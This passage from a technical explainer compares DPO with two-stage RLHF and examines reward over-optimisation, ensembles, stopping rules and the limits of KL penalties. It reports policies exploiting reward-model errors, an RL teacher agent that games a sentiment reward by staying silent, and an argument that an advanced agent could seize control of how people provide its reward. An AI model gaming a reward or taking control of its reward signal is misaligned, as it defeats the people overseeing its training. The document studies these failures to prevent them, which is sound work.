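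Coverage probably explains part of the gap. It fits the narrow-dataset test, where DPO caught up once the stored summaries came from the SFT model. It doesn't explain why an ordinary reward model predicted held-out comparisons better than DPO's implicit reward, since those comparisons were similar to the training data.

The networks' limits could also matter. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the networks can represent the true reward and the best policy. With unlimited data and perfect training, the better route depends on which network falls short:

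| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both routes reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win, but they tie if the networks match |

If the policy network cannot represent the optimal policy but the reward model can represent the true reward, two-stage training can still find that reward and then the best policy the network can represent. DPO instead finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the judges' choices, and that policy may not write the best answers. If only the reward model is too limited, its errors carry over into the policy, while DPO avoids them because it has no separate reward model. InstructGPT may be an example of this second case, because its reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy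 had 175 billion.

Online DPO, in which judges compare pairs generated by the current policy, can beat both routes when the reward and policy networks match in what they can represent but neither can represent its optimum. The setup resembles Swamy and colleagues' experiment, except that Shi and colleagues assume new judgements from people, while Swamy and colleagues used judgements from the reward model.

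Shi and colleagues find that reward models have a separate advantage when data is limited, one that doesn't depend on the networks' limits. In the task they construct, suppose answers have 1,000 measurable features and the true reward depends on only five. DPO's error after n comparisons is then at least proportional to 1,000/n. A reward model restricted to a few features has an error of about 5 × ln(1,000)/n ≈ 35/n, ignoring constants, so it needs about 29 times fewer comparisons. This supports the idea that a simple reward is easier to learn than the policy it leads to. But the number of features to use has to be set in advance. A more practical method, which only favours small weights, has a guaranteed error of at most about √(35/n), and this is lower than DPO's 1,000/n only up to about 29,000 comparisons.

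### On-policy training and forgetting

Two-stage methods usually train the policy on its own answers, and several studies suggest that this also helps a model keep its existing skills. Nearly all of these studies use checkable rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about training on human preferences. InstructGPT was trained on a learned reward instead, and it lost some of its existing skills.

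In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used SFT for some runs and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty for others, with dozens of settings. For the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning damaged old skills much less than SFT did.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to find a solution close to the original model. Suppose a model has to name any even digit when shown an even one. Shown a 4, it originally answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 15%, "8" 5% and an odd digit 20%. Keeping only the correct answers, in their original proportions, gives a policy that answers "4" 75% of the time, "2" 19% and "8" 6%. Its KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. SFT on labels that are always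 "8" would also produce a perfect score, but with a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0. They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfect policy closest to the original model.

In a small experiment of this kind, the KL divergence on the new task, KL(original‖trained), explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The theorem concerns KL(trained‖original), which explained 93%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning when trained on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence, and did equally well when trained on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning.

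They also checked whether the benefit came from learning from wrong answers, which SFT doesn't do. On the chemistry task, reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers preserved old skills about as well as the full method. SimPO, a direct method trained on a fixed set of right and wrong answers, forgot about as much as SFT, and this is the most relevant result for choosing between direct and two-stage training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also concluded that on-policy data mattered more than the KL penalty, and found that sampling new answers only at the start of each pass over the data could give much of the benefit.

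Later studies have questioned both parts of this account. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT came from its settings. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools, lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced the gain on the new task by 1.03 points and the loss on old tasks by 9.27 points. They also taught it chemistry and then tool use without losing the chemistry. These results show that a model can avoid forgetting without on-policy training. They are still compatible with a link between KL and forgetting, since smaller steps probably keep the model closer to where it started. Poor tuning is a less obvious explanation for the results in *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from many settings.

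Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting either. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images and text on a sequence of five recent tasks, including navigation and reading financial charts. Both SFT and reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting. A KL penalty on the new task didn't prevent it, and made the new task harder to learn. Luo and colleagues point out that forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on old prompts, and that new prompts reveal this only if the tasks are similar.

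*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) directly tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting. Higher KL was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each model and dataset had only six runs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, in a small Qwen model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original internal circuits than SFT but learned the new task more slowly.

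### Does SFT only memorise?

"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" (2025) makes the related claim that reinforcement learning teaches skills that transfer to new situations, while SFT teaches a model to repeat what it has seen. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Chu and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 paper, found that SFT steadily reduced performance on unfamiliar versions of a card arithmetic game and a navigation task.

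The demonstrations may have been partly to blame. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written-out reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) found that SFT models often failed because every training example used the same instruction template. With varied instructions and step-by-step reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the tasks Lin tested. The match between teacher and student matters too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

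The amount of data has also favoured reinforcement learning in some comparisons. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight answers per problem. When SFT used the same total, about 138,000 answers, it roughly matched reinforcement learning, even though some 98,000 of the answers were wrong. SFT did better still when 90% of the answers came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, so its best result still required doing reinforcement learning first.

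Formatting errors may also explain some of SFT's apparent failures in this study. The model trained with SFT on one answer per problem from the larger model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the model must usually have failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read.

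## How hard to optimise a learned reward

A learned reward is wrong about some answers, whether it comes from a separate reward model or from the log ratios of a DPO policy. Training against it usually improves a model's answers at first, but too much training makes them worse. Researchers call the learned score the *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is the better measure that it stands in for. *Over-optimisation* is the stage of training in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

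### Why optimisation finds the errors

In the three-answer example, the learned rewards were 1 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. Suppose the true values are 1, 0 and −1, so the reward model is right about A and B and badly wrong about C. Averaged over the answers of the best policy at each penalty weight β, the results are:

| β | Proxy reward | True value | KL from reference | Correlation of proxy and true value |
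|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | −0.28 | 1.89 | −0.94 |

The reference model writes C only 2% of the time, so the reward model overrates its answers by 0.08 on average. About 4% of random pairs of the reference model's answers compare C with A or B, so a test on held-out comparisons would barely detect the error. At β = 0.5, the policy writes C 63% of the time, and the same reward model overrates the policy's answers by 2.5 on average.

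The last column of the table explains when the true value turns. Let s = 1/β. By the formula for π\*, raising s changes the probability of each answer y at the rate

π\*(y) × (r(y) − average r).

Multiplying by the true value of y and summing over all answers gives the rate at which the average true value changes, which equals the covariance of the proxy reward and the true value over the policy's answers. Weakening the penalty therefore helps only while the higher-scoring of the policy's current answers tend to be the better ones. In the example, this stops being true near β = 2.3, at a KL of about 0.04.

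Best-of-N over-optimises too. In the example, its true value rises from 0.58 for a single sample to 0.83 at N = 3, then falls back below 0.58 by N = 12. The peak is higher than the true value at any β because three samples are nearly always enough to avoid B but seldom include a C.

Some errors in a reward model make optimisation less effective without making the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent noise. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point above average on the gold reward. A higher score still means a better answer on average. For the gold reward to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the answers in the reward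 model's training data. In their example, the longer answer was nearly always the better one in training, so the reward model may go on rewarding length even when it no longer helps. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give a similar account, in which strong optimisation moves a policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered.

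Gao and colleagues also discuss the possibility that a policy could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that could.

### Measuring the peak with a gold model

Human judges would have to make a very large number of comparisons to trace the rise and fall of quality, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold reward, and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

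They measured distance from the starting policy as d = √KL and fitted the gain in gold reward, R, with two formulas:

- best-of-N: R = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and proxy. Roughly, a measures how much early optimisation raises the gold reward, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, so overshooting the peak by a given factor loses a smaller share of the peak reward.

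Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes. They settled on the first after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. The second can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, one value of the coefficient a fitted every proxy, while b shrank steadily with size, so the peak was both higher and further out. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same ones four times had no effect.

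Policy size mattered less than one might expect in a comparison of only two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less because it started with better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was about the same. It showed no sign of finding the proxy's errors sooner, as a more capable policy plausibly would.

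Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method can't be used to set the limit for the other. Most of the runs had no KL penalty. Adding one did not change the gold reward at any given KL and only made the policy stop sooner. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### How the ceiling depends on the number of comparisons

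Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, ln M).

One model treats optimisation as choosing from a pool of possible answers. Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and suits a given prompt with probability p. The policy uses M comparisons to pick an answer.

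One half of the proof limits what a KL budget can buy. For any function f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the mean. The old policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so for a normal distribution the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

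gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t turns the right-hand side into σ√(2K).

The other half limits how much the policy can gain from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, it picks the highest of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, which exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) in expectation.

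A simple scheme comes close to this limit. With 5,000 comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among 100 answers, rank them, and pick the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. The limit allows for 10,000 answers, but ln 10,000 is only twice ln 100, so with p = 1 the two gains differ by a factor of about √2. Noisy labels don't change the upper limit or, at a fixed noise level, the rate of growth.

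To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a linear fit in √M and 57.1% for one in M.

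This rules out anything close to proportional growth. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because a straight line in ln M explained 99.0% and fitted slightly better than √ln M when the labels were noisy. √ln M fitted best with the larger proxies. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the apparent effect of more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts.

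More data helps little under this law. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by a factor of only √(ln 1,000,000 / ln 10,000) = √1.5 ≈ 1.22. The increase is somewhat larger if few answers carry over between prompts, reaching 37% with p = 0.01.

The KL budget should grow with ln M. The same hundredfold increase in data allows about 2.3 more units of KL under the simple ranking scheme and about 4.6 more at the upper limit. In best-of-N, that means taking 10 to 100 times as many samples.

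The theorem doesn't predict the fall after the peak. In the proof, the proxy for each answer is its average gold reward given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody compared gets the overall mean. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. A trained network doesn't compute this average, and may give an unfamiliar answer a score of 3 instead of the overall mean. Several of the remedies below in effect make its scores for such answers more conservative.

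In both studies, the gold reward is a model. Gao and colleagues built gold and proxy models from the same GPT-3 family, and they note that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people. A network's judgements may be easier for another network to learn than a person's, in which case real over-optimisation could begin earlier than these curves suggest. Aouad and colleagues used different model families, but no human labels or policy training. Their gold rewards weren't normally distributed, but the law still fitted. Stiennon and colleagues did find that human judges liked the model's summaries less once optimisation went too far, but nobody has fitted either law to human judgements, and a gold model can't reveal errors in those judgements.

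### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO shows the same rise and fall, even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

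Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell for all three methods. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, so even a single pass can be too much. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

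Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as the formula, so the result is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as KL grows than that the formula's logarithmic term is correct.

The cause is partly the gap in DPO's objective described earlier, where comparisons of two answers don't constrain the probability of a third. Rafailov and colleagues give an extreme case in which the data contain two comparisons of the same two answers, and each answer wins one. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss. This includes a policy that splits all its probability between them and one that gives almost all of it to a third answer that no judge has seen. In a small simulated task, DPO, IPO and SLiC all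 moved substantial probability onto unseen sequences.

Such policies, particularly the smaller models, exploit features such as length. A length penalty changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the win rate still peaked and then fell.

### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any score on which they disagree. Suppose four reward models give answer C a 3 and a fifth gives it −1. The average is 2.2, so C still beats A, which scores 1. Taking the lowest score gives −1, which puts C last. A milder option is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance here is 2.56, and subtracting half of it leaves C with 0.92, just below A.

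*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter model provided the gold reward, and in some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, the lowest-score and variance rules did not over-optimise, but plain averaging did when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

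With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Combining them with a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles from a single run, and both beat individual reward models. But sometimes all the members made the same mistake. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that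 were too long, and chat assistants gave formulaic answers.

The two results are compatible. Random seeds and randomly flipped labels cause errors that differ between reward models, so an ensemble can detect them. But if judges tend to favour long answers, every member learns to score long answers higher. In the example, all five would give C a 3, and the ensemble would not detect the error.

Comparisons leave a constant undetermined in each reward model's scores for each prompt, so the lowest of an ensemble's five scores may only come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues made the models comparable by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

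### Adding an SFT loss

DPO can be made pessimistic without an ensemble. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a game in which an opponent chooses a reward function that fits the comparisons but scores the policy's answers low relative to some baseline, such as the judges' preferred answers. The opponent can lower the reward of an answer that nobody compared without worsening the fit, so the policy gains nothing by relying on such answers.

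Under some conditions on the reward functions, the order of the two players' moves doesn't matter. The policy's best reply then has the usual formula for π\*, and substituting DPO's implicit reward reduces the whole game to

DPO loss + (a small weight) × SFT loss on the baseline answers.

In their example, answer a is preferred to answer b in the only comparison. DPO reduces the probability of b to zero but doesn't determine how the probability is split between a and an unseen answer c. The SFT term assigns all of it to a.

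The theory guarantees that the learned policy's shortfall against a good policy shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the data cover that good policy. But the bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 5 this is about 22,000, so the bound is too loose to be very informative for datasets of realistic size.

In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, the gains were small:

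| | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DPO + SFT | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, DPO + SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench score (1–10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

GPT-4 judged the head-to-head comparisons on only 150 prompts per model, so chance could account for a 56% win rate. But all the differences are in the same direction, and the extra term adds almost no overhead. Because the comparisons are between finished models, they don't show whether the SFT term moves the peak. Testing that would require a curve of quality against KL.

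### Collecting fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have judges compare the answers the policy now writes. In the example, a few comparisons of C with A would expose the mistake. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling also doesn't apply to these new comparisons, because it assumes that the developer chooses pairs without any information about which answers are good.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model for each round of optimisation. Covering the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one would increase the gain by b × d × ln k. At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that distances add up across rounds.

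Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they used the gold model to label pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained a new reward model on the labelled pairs. Over-optimisation declined from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

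Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Part of the benefit may come from quantity, because pooling gave the last reward model four times as much data, and 1,000 comparisons is fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn much. Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most robust of the starting points compared, whereas policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Restarting departs from the formula's assumption that each round builds on the distance already covered. It also discards earlier progress, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

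### What to monitor and when to stop

The proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. DPO's training statistics aren't a reliable guide either. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred response was clearly related to win rate.

The log-probability of the preferred answers is harder to interpret. It tends to fall during DPO, which Liu and colleagues treat as a symptom of over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if the reference model was fine-tuned on those same answers, the fall roughly measures KL(π_ref‖π), so it happens whenever the policy moves away from the reference model at all. In their experiments, win rates first improved as the log-probability fell and only later declined, so a fall is best read as a measure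 of distance, like KL.

A second reward model that isn't used in training is more informative, as long as it comes from a different pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, yet two from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. When one model selected an answer, models from the same pretraining run also overrated it, while models from other runs scored it lower. Agreement between reward models also fell as RLHF went on, particularly under a weak penalty. Growing disagreement is a good reason to bring in human judges early, but continued agreement is weaker evidence that training is going well, since the models may share an error.

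The decision to stop training should rest on people's comparisons, or on a checker where the task has one. A workable procedure is to save checkpoints at regular steps of √KL and have judges compare each with the best so far on prompts kept out of training. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so one slightly worse result means little. If two checkpoints in a row fail to improve, training stops and the best checkpoint is restored. That checkpoint should then be measured again on new prompts, because the highest of several noisy results is probably a little too high.

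Developers need to start checking a DPO run well before the end of its first pass through the data. For best-of-N, they can score one large set of samples and use it to work out the results for every smaller N, so the peak is easy to find. If the peak comes too early to be useful, they need a larger or more cautious reward model, or new comparisons of the answers on which the reward models disagree. A weaker penalty or a longer run won't help.

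## When staying close to the imitation model does not protect

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy close to a reference model that behaves acceptably, but this does not guarantee that the policy will behave acceptably too. The KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even if the policy behaves in extreme ways on rare occasions. The reference model also only approximates the people who wrote the demonstrations, and it is least reliable in situations they never faced.

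### Rare answers with enormous scores

Suppose the reference model gives some kind of answer with probability q, and a policy raises this to a small probability p without otherwise changing its behaviour. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is roughly p × ln(p/q), and its average reward rises by about p times the answer's score. If the score is large enough, the policy can gain a lot of reward while the KL divergence stays very small.

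Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this trade has no limit if the reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In the table below, the policy scores above t with probability 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to its average reward. The reference model does so with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

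| Scores above | Policy's probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, gaining the extra reward requires a KL of about 10 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), however extreme the answers are. With a heavy tail, the required KL falls as the answers become more extreme. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference model in all but one answer in a million, so its answers are no better on average, even though its reward is much higher. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Here "catastrophic" means that optimisation brings no real improvement, not that it causes harm.

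A larger β doesn't solve the problem. The formula for π\* divides by Z, the reference model's average of e^(r/β), and for a heavy-tailed reward this average is infinite at every β. No best policy exists, because a policy can always do better by choosing rarer and more overrated answers.

The result is much more encouraging if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. If an answer's reward is its quality v plus an error x, then

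e^((v + x)/β) = e^(v/β) × e^(x/β),

so the policy favours high-quality answers exactly as it would without the errors. As β shrinks, average quality keeps rising, without limit if quality itself has none.

Independence is a strong assumption. It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores answers more than one standard deviation from the mean exactly right, but its scores for the ordinary answers in between have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then nearly all belong to ordinary answers with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores can't push average quality above 1.

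### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed and therefore light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

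Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that Starling scores too highly. The best text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but the chat model's probability of generating it is about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that generated it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out worse cases. Still, heavy tails are probably not the main cause of the over-optimisation in the previous section. Kwa and colleagues suggest that quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the reward model's errors were not independent of true quality.

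The theorem also doesn't show that training finds bad low-KL policies, only that they exist, and trial and error is unlikely to find an answer with a probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues think the failure is more likely when developers cap the KL or adjust β to hold the KL at a target. The policy can then raise its reward without increasing the KL by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may give up quality to do so.

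Limiting rewards to a fixed range prevents this failure, but it can create another. The reward for a stock-trading agent should reflect the size of its gains and losses, which are heavy-tailed. If the reward stops falling beyond a certain loss, the agent has no incentive to avoid a much larger one.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Even with a well-behaved reward, the penalty measures distance from a model of people, not from people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that the first can be small while the second is infinite. Suppose a person never takes some action. An imitator that can't rule it out gives it a probability of 1%, and so does the policy. Then:

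- KL(person‖imitator) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01
- KL(policy‖imitator) = 0
- KL(policy‖person) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the person never does.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that keeps two places near the same town from being far from each other. A policy can therefore be close to the imitation model, and the imitation model close to the demonstrator, while the policy is far from the demonstrator. Behaviour cloning reduces only the divergence between the demonstrator and the imitation model, and the RLHF penalty limits only the divergence between the policy and the imitation model. The policy can also take an action far more often than the imitation model does. If the model gives an action 1% probability, taking it every time adds just ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of KL divergence.

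Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator leaves room for this in unfamiliar situations. Their imitator considers every computer program that might be generating the demonstrators' behaviour. Before seeing any data, it gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and averages the programs' predictions. The proof has four steps:

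1. Choose an event that is simple to describe and has never happened in the data.
2. For every program that models the demonstrators, there is another that behaves identically until the event happens, then searches for a high-reward policy and follows it.
3. The second program needs only a fixed number of extra bits, Δ, to describe the event, the reward and the search. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's.
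4. The event has never happened, so the two programs have made the same predictions, and no amount of data has changed their relative weights.

The imitator therefore has to assign a probability of around 2^(−Δ) to the demonstrators suddenly becoming reward maximisers after the event. A policy that does switch to maximising reward then has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ × ln 2 nats, however long it continues. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, this limit is about 69 nats.

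More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### How far the theorem applies to language models

The theorem counts KL over an agent's whole lifetime. In RLHF on single answers, as with InstructGPT, the KL penalty restarts with each prompt. A policy that had to incur 69 nats on every 500-token answer would average 0.14 nats per token, which is a substantial deterrent. An agent that works for a million tokens without a break would incur the 69 nats only once, an average of 0.00007 per token. The theorem is therefore more worrying for long-running agents, and a low KL per token is poor evidence that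 they are behaving like their demonstrators.

The imitator in the proof is also impossible to build. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, and cite an argument that neural networks generalise well because they, like the imitator, favour short programs. But a real network may assign a much higher or lower probability to a sudden change of behaviour than the ideal imitator would. The theorem also doesn't prove that near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take that claim from an earlier argument that an advanced agent could secure the most reward by taking control of how people provide it.

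To test whether a real model leaves similar openings, they used Mixtral, an open-weight language model, to write 256-token conversations between a teacher and a student. A reinforcement-learning agent took over the teacher's turns and earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each student reply sounded. A fixed penalty per token had either stopped the agent from learning or failed to restrain it, so they built a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the network.

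With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. It used most of its KL budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the ordinary Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 85%.

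Longer conversations with the same total KL limit had at least as large a share of empty turns, even though their KL per token was lower. This supports the claim that an agent can switch to a simple pattern with a one-time increase in KL and then continue the pattern while adding little more.

The evidence that the agent was further from people than from Mixtral is weaker. A limit of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference model does once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, but they didn't check the training data, and transcripts with missing text may be more common than silent teachers. The experiment also did not test one part of the theory. In the proof, the imitator can't rule out reward maximisation because reward maximisation is simple to describe. Silence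 is also simple, but for reasons unrelated to reward.

### When a cloned policy is too certain

Cloned robot policies can rule out too much in unfamiliar situations, whereas Cohen and colleagues' imitator rules out too little. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied policies that choose each movement from a normal distribution, with a neural network setting its mean and standard deviation. In their experiments, the standard deviation shrank towards zero away from the demonstrations, where the network should have been less certain.

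If the policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the cloned policy has μ₀ and σ₀, the KL divergence is

ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − ½.

Suppose the means differ by 0.5 and σ is 0.1. The divergence is 12.5 if σ₀ is also 0.1, but about 1,300 if σ₀ is 0.01, and the gradient pulling the policy towards the cloned mean is a hundred times larger. The penalty is therefore strongest where the clone had no training data and its mean is most likely to be wrong.

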